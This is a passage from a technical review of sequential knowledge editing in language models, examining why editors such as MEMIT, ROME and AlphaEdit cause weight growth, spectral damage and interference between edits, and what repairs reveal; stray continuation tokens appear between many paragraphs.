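The quantity that grows here is the total squared length of the outputs for ordinary text. In the earlier example with 4 and 1 on the diagonal of C, it rises from 5 to 22.5. The simpler edit, which ignores C, would have raised it to 24. Using C thus disturbs ordinary outputs less, but it makes the weights larger, with a plain squared norm of 14.8 instead of 9.

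### From longer targets to compound growth

Targets tend to be longer than the outputs they replace for a simple reason. The search for v′ starts at v and adds a correction δ, so

‖v′‖² = ‖v‖² + 2v·δ + ‖δ‖²

If δ has no consistent direction relative to v, the middle term averages about zero while the last term is always positive, so the norm tends to grow. If the corrections kept the same typical size, each edit would add about the same amount to the squared norm, and the norm would grow roughly with the square root of the number of edits. Exponential growth requires corrections that get larger as the matrix's norm grows.

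Liu and colleagues looked for such a relation by stopping at several points in a run of edits, sampling facts and averaging the squared lengths of v and v′. Both averages rose with the squared norm of W in roughly a straight line:

average ‖v′‖² ≈ s′‖W‖² + b′

average ‖v‖² ≈ s‖W‖² + b

The slope s′ was consistently larger than s. The keys' lengths hardly changed during the run, so 1/‖k‖² can stand as a constant, q. Putting these relations into the lemma gives

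average ‖Wₙ‖² ≈ R · average ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + q(b′ − b), where R = 1 + q(s′ − s)

R is greater than 1, so the squared norm grows like a debt with compound interest. Larger weights lead to longer target values, and writing these into the matrix makes the weights larger still. The full solution is

average ‖Wₙ‖² ≈ Rⁿ(‖W₀‖² + a) − a, where a = (b′ − b)/(s′ − s)

This formula gives growth only if ‖W₀‖² + a is positive, which means targets must be longer on average than old outputs at the start of the run.

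The table shows the squared norm as a multiple of its original value, assuming it compounds at a made-up rate of 0.2% per edit and ignoring the constant a.

| Edits | Each edit adds 0.2% of the current value | Each edit adds 0.2% of the original value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.22 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 3 |
| 5,000 | 22,000 | 11 |

With compounding, the squared norm doubles about every 350 edits, so half of its final value always comes from the last 350. The norm grows 2.7-fold in 1,000 edits and about 150-fold in 5,000. For the first hundred edits, compound growth is almost impossible to tell apart from steady growth. This smooth process could look like a sudden failure if the model still works after moderate growth but not after extreme growth.

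The rescaling of the residual stream plausibly explains the feedback. Once an edited layer adds a very long vector to the stream, a correction of the old size changes the rescaled stream less, so the search has to produce a larger correction to make the new answer probable. However, *Norm Anchors* establishes the relation by measurement and does not derive it from how the network works.

Real keys overlap, so a new edit often starts from an output that earlier edits have already lengthened. If all the edited keys were perpendicular to each other and C were the identity, earlier edits would not change the old output for a new key. A stability analysis published with the editor HSE assumed perpendicular keys, an assumption that Liu and colleagues criticise as hard to satisfy in practice.

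### How well the data support exponential growth

The lemma is exact, but the exponential law depends on relations that Liu and colleagues only fitted to data: the constant key length and the two straight lines, including the difference in their slopes. They repeated the fits for the general form with C and found the same pattern. They also plotted the logarithm of the norm against the number of MEMIT edits for Llama-3 and GPT-J. Straight lines fitted both plots well, as expected if growth is exponential.

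A fit of this kind holds only for the part of the run it covers. The GPT-J norms in *Spectral Characterization* imply that the squared norm grew by about 0.40% per edit over the first 2,000 MEMIT edits, but only 0.033% per edit over the next 8,000. At the earlier rate, the norm would have reached about 400 million times its original size instead of 200 times. Over the whole run, the growth was closer to linear than exponential, at about 2.7 units of norm per edit at first and 1.9 later. In the *Norm Anchors* experiments, GPT-J's scores under MEMIT had already collapsed by 1,600 edits, so the later growth probably happened in a broken model, where the fitted relations need not hold.

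A test with reordered edits shows that the size of early updates matters. Liu and colleagues ranked 4,000 CounterFact facts by the size of the update MEMIT would make to the original model for each one. They then edited the facts in three orders: the usual order, smallest to largest, and largest to smallest. The table gives the summary Score, which is about 50 for a broken model.

| Editor and number of edits | Usual order | Smallest first | Largest first |
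|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 300 edits | 85.9 | 84.9 | 51.5 |
| AlphaEdit, 1,500 edits | 81.8 | 82.8 | 54.7 |

Applying the largest updates first ruined the model much earlier, as the feedback argument predicts. But steady accumulation would also do more damage in this order, so this test cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

### Three upper limits

Liu and colleagues derive an upper limit on the norm, which depends on how the editor handles earlier edits. In the formulas below, r is the gap between an edit's target and the output from which the editor measures that gap, and n is the number of edits.

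An editor that ignores earlier edits, such as standard MEMIT, adds rkᵀ(C + kkᵀ)⁻¹ to the weights with each edit. An editor that accounts for earlier keys, such as AlphaEdit, also includes kkᵀ for every previous key inside the brackets, which makes the inverse smaller in those keys' directions. The batch-equivalent editor recomputes the whole change from the original weights.

The proofs assume that no gap is longer than a constant ρ and no key is longer than a constant κ. They also assume that the keys cover every direction, meaning that for any unit vector u, the average of (k·u)² over the keys stays above a positive constant α. The smallest eigenvalue of C, written m, measures how strongly ordinary text uses its least-used direction. Liu and colleagues regard these conditions as mild.

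| Type of editor | Upper limit on the norm after n edits | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores earlier edits | ‖W₀‖ + ρn / (2√m) | Linear |
| Includes earlier keys | ‖W₀‖ + (ρκ/α)(1 + ln n) | Logarithmic |
| Batch-equivalent | ‖W₀‖ + ρκ/α | None |

The linear limit comes from bounding a single update. The norm of rkᵀ(C + kkᵀ)⁻¹ is the length of r times the length of (C + kkᵀ)⁻¹k. By a standard formula for the inverse, the second vector equals C⁻¹k / (1 + kᵀC⁻¹k). If z is the length of C^(−½)k, this vector's length is at most z/((1 + z²)√m). The fraction z/(1 + z²) is largest at z = 1, where it equals ½, so the norm of each update is at most ρ/(2√m), and the norm of the sum of n updates is at most nρ/(2√m). The limit does not depend on key length because the formula divides by a term that grows with key length.

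For an editor that includes earlier keys, the matrix in brackets grows with every edit. After i edits it is at least iα in every direction, so its inverse is at most 1/(iα) and the i-th update is at most ρκ/(iα). Since 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/n is at most 1 + ln n, the first n updates add up to at most (ρκ/α)(1 + ln n).

The batch-equivalent editor's total change is RKᵀA⁻¹, where R now holds all the gaps, K holds all the edited keys, and A is the matrix in brackets. The norm of R is at most ρ√n, K can stretch a vector by at most κ√n, and the norm of A⁻¹ is at most 1/(nα). Multiplying these bounds cancels n, so the norm of the total change is at most ρκ/α.

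Some editors trim each update after computing it, as RECT does when it discards small weight changes. If the trimming never enlarges an update, the underlying editor's limit on weight growth still applies, but trimming does not make linear growth sublinear.

### Targets that move away

To show that norms can grow at these rates, Liu and colleagues use a matrix with a single entry. They set C, every key and every gap to 1. An editor that ignores earlier edits then adds ½ with each edit, while one that includes earlier keys adds 1/(i + 1) at the i-th edit. After n edits, the batch-equivalent editor's total change is n/(n + 1).

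| Edits | Ignores earlier edits | Includes earlier keys | Batch-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 4.2 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.5 | 0.999 |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 8.8 | 0.9999 |

However, the three columns describe different requests. The batch-equivalent editor measures each gap from the original weight, so a gap of 1 always means the same target. The other two measure it from the latest weight, so the target has to move further away after every edit for the gap to stay at 1. With a fixed target, an editor that ignores earlier edits would halve the gap each time and settle at the target, so the total change would be at most 1.

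The worst case for these editors therefore occurs only if the targets keep moving further away as the weights grow. *Norm Anchors* reports measurements of this behaviour.

### Reconciling linear limits with exponential growth

The linear limit holds only while ρ is fixed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the gaps and keys can grow with the weights when a model is close to collapse, and they say this is why explosive growth does not contradict their theorem.

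The same proof covers the case where the gap can be as large as c‖W‖, for some constant c. For an editor that ignores earlier edits, the limit on a single update becomes c‖W‖/(2√m), so each edit can multiply the norm by up to 1 + c/(2√m), which allows exponential growth. For an editor that includes earlier keys, the i-th edit can multiply the norm by up to 1 + cκ/(αi), which approaches 1 as i increases. The product of these factors over n edits grows roughly as n^(cκ/α), which is much faster than logarithmic growth but slower than exponential. If cκ/α is 2, for example, ten times as many edits allow a norm roughly 100 times as large.

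The basic version of the batch-equivalent editor avoids the problem because it computes keys and gaps on the original model, where edited weights cannot affect them. Its advantage therefore comes partly from measuring the gap on the original model, not only from how it combines the edits. The version that computes targets on the model as edited so far lacks this guarantee.

The two groups still differ on when the feedback begins. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* places the scaling near collapse, while *Norm Anchors* fits it across the whole observed range. Early growth is weak evidence for either view because compound and steady growth look alike at first. The keys are a smaller concern than the gaps. Editing only one layer cannot change that layer's keys, because they come from earlier parts of the network. When several layers are edited, changes in the early ones can lengthen the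 keys that reach the later ones.

### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that keys cover every direction fails in some of the experiments. In Llama-3-8B, keys have 14,336 entries, so 10,000 edited keys must leave at least 4,336 independent directions uncovered. The average of (k·u)² in those directions is zero, so no positive α exists for the edited keys alone. Keys from ordinary text cover these directions, but their contribution stays fixed, and the proofs require a contribution that grows with the number of edits. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 entries, so the assumption could hold for that model after enough edits.

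Weaker limits hold without this assumption. The argument for the linear limit also applies to editors that include earlier keys. When applied to all the keys together, it gives a limit for the batch-equivalent editor that grows with the square root of n, as long as the gaps do not exceed ρ. In Qwen3-8B, the norm of the first edited layer under this editor was still rising at the end of the CounterFact run, but more slowly than before. It increased by 7 between 1,000 and 2,000 edits and by 3 between 9,000 and 10,000.

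Measurements of AlphaEdit's updates also conflict with the logarithmic argument, which requires the ceiling on each update to fall as edits accumulate. *More Edits, More Stable* reports that AlphaEdit's updates grew steadily as the method wrote 20,000 zsRE facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct in batches of 100. Either the gaps grew faster than the protection from earlier keys, or the keys did not cover enough directions.

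Even where the assumptions hold, an editor's weight norm may stay far below its upper limit, so an editor with a smaller upper limit does not necessarily have a smaller norm. The theorem also does not fix the constants, and a logarithmic limit with a large ρκ/α can exceed a linear one for thousands of edits. The evidence that the editors differ in this order comes from the experiments, in which weight norms grew fastest for editors that ignored earlier edits and slowest for the batch-equivalent ones.

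### Editors that normalise gradients

UltraEdit, RLEdit and StableEdit avoid part of the feedback in a different way. They take the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output instead of searching for a target value, then subtract a running average of earlier gradients and divide by a running measure of their spread. RLEdit also passes the result through a trained network. Each editor then finds a weight change that fits these normalised gradients, with a penalty on large changes.

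*More Edits, More Stable* proves that the average squared size of an update made with normalisation stays below a fixed limit, and that updates for unrelated edits become perpendicular on average as the run continues. These results do not put a fixed limit on the weights, because even perpendicular updates add up. The sum of 10,000 updates of size 1 has a norm of 100 if they are exactly perpendicular and 10,000 if they all point the same way. Normalisation can thus replace linear growth with square-root growth.

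The proof also assumes much of the stability it is meant to explain. It assumes that the true average and spread of the gradients change by amounts that shrink faster than 1/n. The paper argues that small updates keep these changes small, but keeping updates below a fixed limit does not guarantee that the changes shrink. Since nobody can observe the true values directly, the paper checks the running estimates and finds that they soon settle down. This is weak support, because each new batch moves a running average less as data accumulates, even if the underlying gradients keep drifting.

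Measured updates behaved as the theorem predicts. Over the 20,000 zsRE edits, UltraEdit's and StableEdit's updates stayed limited in size on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and successive updates were nearly perpendicular on GPT-J.

Testing StableEdit without its normalisation reveals less about weight growth than it might seem to. After 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B, edit success was 78.9% with normalisation and 39.13% without it, a drop the paper calls a dramatic collapse. But the unedited model scored 39.14%, and its generalization and locality scores were equally close to those of the model edited without normalisation. The updates had become too small to have any effect, so the model had failed to learn the new facts rather than broken down.

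## Ill-conditioned weights, fragile directions and interference between edits

The norm measures how much a matrix has grown but not in which directions. Direction matters because random changes of equal norm could either ruin Llama-3-8B or leave it almost unharmed. Researchers have looked for the vulnerable directions in the edited weights, in the activations they produce, and in the keys of the facts.

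### Singular values and the condition number

A matrix stretches some inputs more than others. For example, the matrix M with rows (10, 0) and (0, 0.1) turns the input (1, 0) into (10, 0) and (0, 1) into (0, 0.1). The factors 10 and 0.1 are its singular values, and their ratio, 100, is its condition number. Every matrix has perpendicular input directions that it stretches by its singular values and turns into perpendicular output directions, but these directions seldom line up with the coordinate axes as they do here.

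When the condition number is large, a small change in the input can cause a large relative change in the output. Changing the input from (0, 1) to (0.01, 1), a 1% change, moves the output from (0, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1). That shift is as long as the original output, so the relative change is 100%, which is the worst case. Changing the input from (1, 0) to (1, 0.01) is also a 1% change, but it moves the output from (10, 0) to (10, 0.001), a relative change of only 0.01%.

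The earlier 2 × 2 examples started from a matrix with a condition number of 1. The ordinary ROME edit, which gives the rows (1, 0) and (2, 2), raises the condition number to 4.3. The disabling edit, which gives the rows (21, 10) and (158, 80), raises it to about 319. The squares of the singular values sum to the squared norm, so if the largest singular value keeps growing, the norm must eventually grow too.

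### The condition number during a run of edits

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* that a rising condition number destroys general ability. They consider a stored fact unrelated to the edit, with Wk = v. After an update ΔW, the key k usually no longer returns v. They measure the disturbance by the shift Δk in the key that would make the edited matrix W̃ = W + ΔW return v again.

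If W is square and invertible, the bound on this shift takes two steps. The requirement W̃(k + Δk) = Wk gives Δk = −W̃⁻¹ΔWk, and taking lengths gives

‖Δk‖/‖k‖ ≤ κ̂‖ΔW‖/‖W‖, where κ̂ = ‖W‖‖W̃⁻¹‖

For matrices, the double bars here mean the largest singular value, not the Frobenius norm. The number κ̂ is close to W's condition number κ when the update is small.

The edited matrix in a language model has more columns than rows, so it turns some inputs into zero. If it also has full rank, as Ma and colleagues assume, their bound becomes

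‖Δk‖/‖k‖ ≤ κ̂‖E₁₁‖/‖W‖ + Ψ(κ̂E₁₂/‖W‖), where Ψ(F) = ‖F‖/√(1 + ‖F‖²)

E₁₁ is the part of the update that acts on inputs to which W responds, and E₁₂ is the part that acts on inputs that W maps to zero. The definition of κ̂ now uses only the square part of the edited matrix that acts on the first kind of input. Ma and colleagues prove that κ̂ is at most κ/γ if γ = 1 − κ‖E₁₁‖/‖W‖ is positive.

They then edited Llama-2-7B one CounterFact fact at a time. With ROME, MEMIT and MEND, the condition number rose rapidly, especially late in the run. The largest singular value increased while the smallest barely changed. The table gives the largest singular value of the sum of all updates so far.

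| Editor | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 7.5 | 15.6 | 23.4 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.1 | 75.5 | 127.9 | 191.0 |
| ROME | 7.3 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 57.6 |

Ma and colleagues tested general ability on mathematics problems, dialogue summarization, question answering and natural language inference. When they edited Llama-2-7B with zsRE facts, scores stayed fairly stable for about 50 edits with ROME and MEMIT and fell noticeably after 100. With MEND, scores fell within 20 edits. On CounterFact, steep rises in the condition number often coincided with rapid drops in task scores.

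This correlation cannot separate the effect of the condition number from that of the size of the weights. The smallest singular value hardly changed, so the condition number rose almost entirely because the largest one grew, and the norm rose with it. Ma and colleagues also plotted only one randomly chosen matrix for MEMIT and MEND, which edit several layers.

The bound does not settle the matter either, because the largest singular value, ‖W‖, appears both in κ̂ and in the denominator and so cancels out. Suppose an update adds 0.01 to the lower left entry of M. The key (1, 0) then has to become (1, −0.1) to still return (10, 0), a shift of 10%. If M's first entry were 1,000 instead of 10, M's condition number would rise from 100 to 10,000, but the key would still need a shift of 10%. A rising largest singular value therefore loosens the bound only if the updates grow too, as Liu and colleagues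 found in *Norm Anchors*.

The condition on γ also requires ‖E₁₁‖ to be less than W's smallest singular value, but Ma and colleagues checked only that some of the updates were much smaller than W's largest singular value.

### Weak directions in the activations

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) look for the weakness in a model's activations instead of its weights. They ran 100,000 prompts of web text through each unedited model and recorded the output of the feed-forward block's second matrix. These outputs, minus their average, form the columns of a matrix H. The typical (root-mean-square) variation of the outputs along H's k-th singular direction is σ_k/√n, where σ_k is the k-th singular value and n is the number of prompts.

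Suppose an edit changes an output by Δh, and let c_k be the component of this change along the k-th direction. Ren and colleagues compare it with the typical variation:

R_k = √n|c_k|/σ_k

An R_k of 1 means that the edit changes the output as much as the output normally varies from prompt to prompt.

In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the singular values of H range from 3.85 × 10⁻⁵ to 4,922.3, giving a condition number of 1.28 × 10⁸. Its effective rank, an estimate of how many directions the outputs effectively use, is 2,066 out of 4,096. Outputs typically vary by about 15.6 in the strongest direction and by about 0.0000001 in the weakest. A change of 0.001 is therefore negligible in the strongest direction, where R_k is 0.00006, but far exceeds the typical variation in the weakest, where R_k is about 8,200.

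The central theorem follows directly from this definition. If an edit changes the output by similar absolute amounts in all directions, the relative change is largest in the weakest ones. If successive edits all push the same way, R_k grows in proportion to their number. Ren and colleagues do not claim that edits concentrate on weak directions, or that these directions carry important information. They say that a large R_k does not by itself mean the model will fail, and they describe the theory as a falsifiable hypothesis.

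The measurements are weaker evidence for the theorem's amplification than they first appear. After a single edit with AlphaEdit, MEMIT or ROME, R_k exceeded 1 in 4,095 of the 4,096 directions in layer 30, and its values were nearly identical for all three editors. Yet one edit with these methods usually leaves a model working. In layer 15, AlphaEdit's average R_k was 20.9, but nearly all of that comes from a single direction with a value of about 81,100. The other directions average about 1.1, and almost all of them exceed 1, so their values must be very similar. The change was therefore small in directions where the outputs normally vary little, whereas the theorem's amplification requires changes of similar absolute size across directions.

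Outputs for two different prompts would also differ by about the typical variation in every direction. The average change had a length of 9.00 in layer 30 for all three editors but only 0.03 to 0.53 in layer 31, which is odd because layer 31 receives layer 30's output. A mismatch between the prompts used before and after editing could explain both results. The extreme value in the weakest direction may also be an artefact, because 32-bit floating-point numbers carry about seven significant digits, too few to distinguish a singular value 100 million times smaller than the largest from zero.

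Ren and colleagues also tested whether a larger R_k goes with worse editing results. At several points in a run of edits, they took the median R_k in each edited layer, averaged these medians and compared the average with four scores. One score, portability, measures whether the model can reason from the new fact. The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

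| Score | MEMIT | ROME | WISE | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit success | −0.96* | −0.86* | −0.77* | −0.20 |
| Generalization | −0.42 | −0.86* | −0.08 | 0.64 |
| Locality | −0.73* | −0.91* | −0.49 | 0.03 |
| Portability | −0.81* | −0.86* | −0.66 | 0.35 |

The p-values are consistent with only nine data points per editor, all from successive stages of editing. With ROME and MEMIT, R_k rises and performance falls as edits accumulate, so almost any quantity that grows with the number of edits would show a strong negative correlation with performance. AlphaEdit's lack of correlation is just as hard to interpret, because its performance stayed fairly stable and there was little decline to correlate with R_k. Ren and colleagues suggest that its projection limits the interference.

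### Strong directions in the weights

*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* locates general ability in the strongest directions of the weights, not in weak ones. The study, which introduces a repair called REVIVE, splits each feed-forward matrix of Llama-3-8B into components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each component takes the part of the input along vᵢ, multiplies it by σᵢ and outputs the result along uᵢ. In the first experiment, the researchers kept only the strongest components, just enough for their singular values to add up to 5% of the total. The model recovered about 62.6% of its original performance on four GLUE tasks. A model can score points on such tasks by guessing, so these components do not necessarily hold 62.6% of the ability.

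The second experiment tested sensitivity. The researchers sorted the components by strength and divided them into ten groups, each with a tenth of the sum of the singular values. They then added random changes of equal Frobenius norm, each affecting only inputs along one group's directions. Changes to the strongest two groups sharply reduced GLUE scores, while changes to the weakest three did little or no harm. The corresponding test with output directions gave a similar pattern.

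However, the groups differ in size. Strong components have larger singular values, so fewer of them make up a tenth of the total. A change of fixed norm is then spread over fewer directions and alters each one more. This concentration may explain some of the apparent fragility of the strong directions.

To test real edits, the researchers used MEMIT to write 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama-3-8B in 20 rounds of 100. Edit success and GLUE scores were stable at first, fell rapidly after round 10 and were close to zero by round 20. The edited matrix's strongest directions gradually rotated until they were nearly perpendicular to the original ones. With AlphaEdit, the directions rotated more slowly. GLUE scores had collapsed after about 8,000 edits, and after 10,000 the strong direction that the researchers tracked in the edited matrix had a similarity of no more than 0.3 to any original direction.

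The timing only partly supports the idea that corruption of the strong directions caused the decline in performance. The measured similarity between the strongest part of the matrix and the original dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance was already falling. Individual directions rotated more gradually, so their rotation could have contributed earlier.

Rotation can also be a by-product of weight growth. If an edit changes M's lower right entry from 0.1 to 50, the strongest input direction switches from (1, 0) to the perpendicular direction (0, 1), but the output for (1, 0) is still (10, 0). A large new component can therefore outrank an old one without damaging it. This could happen in MEMIT, because its summed updates become very large.

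### Whether both accounts can hold

The two accounts concern different matrices, but the matrices are related. Ren and colleagues recorded the outputs of W, so H = WK, where K holds the keys for their prompts. Apart from the subtraction of the average, this gives

HHᵀ = WCWᵀ, where C = KKᵀ

An output direction is therefore weak in H if W stretches inputs only slightly towards it, or if the inputs that lead there rarely occur in ordinary text. If C were the identity, H and W would have the same strong and weak output directions.

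Even then, the two findings would be compatible. With M as the weight matrix, outputs would typically vary by 10 along the first coordinate and by 0.1 along the second. A change of 0.1 is 1% of the typical variation along the first coordinate and 100% along the second, as the theory of weak directions predicts. But the model may depend far more on the first coordinate, so that changing it does more harm.

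The accounts compete as explanations of collapse, and the evidence favours the one based on strong directions. Equal-sized changes to the weights' weak output directions did little harm, although R_k would tend to be large there. This result also weakens the argument from the condition number, because the worst case in Ma and colleagues' bound comes from the weakest direction. But it doesn't directly test the weak-direction theory, because C is not the identity in a real model and the weak directions of the weights and activations can differ.

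In Ren and colleagues' own data, ROME also disrupts strong directions. They compared the ten strongest output directions in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after editing, using a similarity score where 1 means unchanged and 0 means perpendicular. The score was 0.971 after 10 ROME edits, 0.274 after 20 and 0.029 after 50. With AlphaEdit it was still 0.973 after 1,000 edits. Their figures for larger sets, which include weaker directions, are less reliable. For the 2,000 strongest directions, the score under AlphaEdit was 0.003 after one edit, 0.940 after two and 0.002 after four, but the second edit is unlikely to have undone a rotation caused by the first.

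### How one edit changes another fact

Fragile directions do not explain why an edit about one subject should affect facts about others. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, trace this interference to overlap between keys. The group, which also developed WilKE, started from ROME's formula. The i-th edit has the key kᵢ and closes the gap δᵢ between its target and the current output:

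Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + δᵢ(C⁻¹kᵢ)ᵀ/(kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

Multiplying both sides by the key kⱼ of some other fact gives the effect on that fact:

Wᵢkⱼ = Wᵢ₋₁kⱼ + p(kᵢ, kⱼ)δᵢ, where p(kᵢ, kⱼ) = kᵢᵀC⁻¹kⱼ/(kᵢᵀC⁻¹kᵢ)

The other fact's output therefore moves in the same direction as the edited fact's, scaled by the overlap p. Over n edits, the disturbance to a fact the model learned in training is the sum of p(kᵢ, kⱼ)δᵢ over all of them. For a fact inserted by edit j, only later edits count, because ROME made the output exactly right at that point:

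Wₙkⱼ = vⱼ + p(kⱼ₊₁, kⱼ)δⱼ₊₁ + … + p(kₙ, kⱼ)δₙ

Here vⱼ is the target value for edit j. Early edits thus suffer more interference than late ones.

The formula accounts for the forgetting in the earlier 2 × 2 example, where C was the identity. The first edit gave the key (2, 1) the value (2, 6). The second had the key (1, 0) and the gap (0, −1). The overlap is 2/1 = 2, so the first fact's output moves by (0, −2), from (2, 6) to (2, 4). If the edits are made in the opposite order, the overlap is 2/5 = 0.4 and the gap is (0, 3), so the output for (1, 0) moves by (0, 1.2), from (1, 1) to (1, 2.2). The overlap depends on the order of the edits because the keys have different lengths.

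Multiplying a key by C^(−½), called whitening, shrinks directions that ordinary text uses heavily. For other choices of C, the overlap is the dot product of the two whitened keys divided by the squared length of the whitened edited key. If C is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, whitening turns (2, 1) into (1, 1) and (1, 0) into (0.5, 0). The overlap when editing (2, 1) then falls from 0.4 to 0.25 for the common key (1, 0) but rises from 0.2 to 0.5 for the rare key (0, 1).

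An edit leaves another fact's output unchanged only if the two whitened keys are perpendicular. A space with 6,400 dimensions, as in GPT-2 XL, can hold at most 6,400 mutually perpendicular keys. If a network stores more items than it has dimensions, some of them must overlap, which is called superposition. Hu and colleagues measured the overlaps in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 families and found superposition in every layer they examined. The overlaps averaged zero and most were close to zero, but a few pairs of facts overlapped strongly. Larger models had less overlap.

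Hu and colleagues conclude that superposition is the fundamental reason long runs of edits fail. Their derivation proves only that overlapping keys cause interference under ROME's formula. Batch editors can write thousands of facts at once, so overlapping keys do not prevent a matrix from storing the edited facts. Overlap does the most damage when the editor ignores earlier edits.

Overlap also doesn't predict which models tolerate the most edits. Ma and colleagues found that after 300 MEMIT edits, GPT-2 XL's task scores had hardly changed, while those of the much larger Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B were close to zero. If larger models have less overlap, they should have tolerated the edits better.

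### When disturbances add up

How fast interference accumulates depends on the directions of the corrections, although Hu and colleagues describe the accumulation as linear. Like weight updates, corrections add up fastest if they all point the same way and much more slowly if they are perpendicular to each other. The measured overlaps average zero, so many of the disturbances may also cancel.

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DeltaEdit*, include these directions in their analysis. They write each update as a column times a row, Δᵢ = αᵢβᵢᵀ. The vector αᵢ is the correction to the output, and the dot product βᵢ·k determines how strongly a key k triggers it. For ROME, αᵢ is the gap δᵢ and βᵢ·k is the overlap p(kᵢ, k). They define the "superimposed noise" on edit e as

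‖Σᵢ Δᵢkₑ‖² − ‖Δₑkₑ‖²

The first term includes the effects of all edits on the key kₑ, and the second includes only that of edit e itself. Expanding the squares gives the sum of

(βᵢ·kₑ)(βⱼ·kₑ)(αᵢ·αⱼ)

over all pairs of edits i and j except the pair (e, e). The noise is therefore large when keys trigger the wrong corrections and these corrections point in similar directions. Overlap of both kinds also helps to explain the growth of the largest singular value in Ma and colleagues' measurements. Their extreme example is an editor that repeats the same update N times, which multiplies the largest singular value of the sum by N.

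This noise is a flawed measure of error because it includes the effects of edits made before edit e. An exact editor such as ROME already accounts for those effects when it computes the gap, so only later edits can move the output away from its target again.

Cao and colleagues tracked the average noise while editing CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, and into Llama-3-8B with AlphaEdit. They counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the most probable one. Success declined as the noise rose, and fell sharply once the noise passed a certain level. As with the norm and the condition number, noise and success both change with the number of edits, so the curves alone do not establish that noise caused the decline.

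On GPT-2 XL, the average value of βᵢ·k for facts other than the edited one was much smaller with AlphaEdit than with MEMIT, which is consistent with AlphaEdit withstanding more edits. But AlphaEdit still got much worse as edits accumulated. Cao and colleagues infer that editors must reduce the overlap between corrections as well as between keys.

That inference is plausible but uncertain, because they averaged positive and negative overlaps. Large overlaps of opposite sign would cancel in the average, even though each could still disturb a fact. A few strongly overlapping pairs could therefore also explain AlphaEdit's decline, and so could corrections that grow with the weights.

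## What repairs reveal about the cause

Weight growth, damaged directions and interference between edits all get worse over a long editing run, so measurements alone cannot show which of them ruins the model. Repairs are a better test because each one changes a suspected cause, and if that cause is the right one, the model should withstand more edits. However, most repairs change several things at once, which makes the results harder to interpret.

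Most of the evidence comes from four studies. Gupta and colleagues' ENCORE paper and *Spectral Characterization* wrote 100 facts per update, while *Norm Anchors* and *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* wrote one at a time. *Rethinking* counts an edit as successful only if the new answer is the most probable one, so a broken model scores about zero. On CounterFact, the other three compare the probabilities of the new and old answers, so a broken model scores about 50%.

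### Trimming each update

RECT and PRUNE both reduce the weight change after the editor computes it. RECT, proposed by Gu and colleagues, sets the smaller changes to zero. PRUNE, from Ma and colleagues' work on the condition number, shrinks the largest singular values of the change. If the model collapses because its weights have grown too large in a few directions, PRUNE should delay the collapse.

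In *Norm Anchors*, Liu and colleagues define collapse as the first checkpoint where the summary Score is 60 or lower. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE all collapsed at 400 CounterFact edits. On GPT-J, MEMIT and PRUNE collapsed at 1,600 edits and RECT at 2,800. RECT, which drops small changes, therefore delayed collapse only on GPT-J, while PRUNE, which limits singular values, didn't delay it on either model. This counts against the condition number as the main cause, although Liu and colleagues ran PRUNE from AlphaEdit's code rather than its developers' own.

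A trim might also fail because it is too weak. In *Rethinking*, Liu and colleagues varied the trimming strength from 0, which leaves the update unchanged, to 1, which can remove it entirely. They tested RECT, PRUNE and two similar methods: AdaEdit, which discards components with small singular values, and SPHERE, which steers updates away from the main directions of the weights. They applied these methods to a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Stronger trimming delayed the collapse by at most a few hundred edits and made edits less successful.

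These repairs make each update smaller but don't change how the editor chooses the next target or which earlier edits it protects. Smaller updates only delay the failure if each one still disturbs old facts a little.

### The parts of AlphaEdit

AlphaEdit restricts the update while computing it. For one fact, its formula is

Wₙ = Wₙ₋₁ + rkᵀP(λI + K₁K₁ᵀP + kkᵀP)⁻¹

Here r is the gap between the target and the current output, K₁ holds the keys of earlier edits, I is the identity matrix and λ is a constant. The matrix P removes every direction that the preserved keys use. For a preserved key k₀, Pk₀ is zero, so the update does not change the output for k₀. Ordinary text uses almost every direction at least slightly, so in practice AlphaEdit treats rarely used directions as unused.

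In the 2 × 2 example, suppose ordinary text uses only the first coordinate. P then has 0 and 1 on its diagonal and turns the subject's key (2, 1) into (0, 1). With no earlier edits and λ close to zero, AlphaEdit changes the second row of W from (0, 1) to (0, 6). W now maps the subject's key to the requested (2, 6) and still maps the common key (1, 0) to (1, 0). However, the edited matrix has a norm of 6.1, compared with 3 after ROME's simplest edit, so protecting ordinary keys can make the weights grow faster.

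AlphaEdit's formula differs from sequential MEMIT's in three ways: it adds the projection P, includes the earlier keys K₁, and penalises large weight changes through the λI term. When Liu and colleagues removed K₁ in *Rethinking*, AlphaEdit lasted only hundreds of edits instead of thousands. Including the earlier keys helped in a similar way in MEMIT and EMMET, which have no projection. In MEMIT, giving the earlier keys even half their full weight made the model more stable than giving them none. Most of AlphaEdit's advantage in long runs thus seems to come from including the earlier keys.

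This supports the view that interference between edits matters. But including earlier keys also enlarges the matrix in brackets, which makes later updates smaller. The experiment therefore does not separate the effect of interference from the effect of weight growth.

### Stopping early and penalising growth

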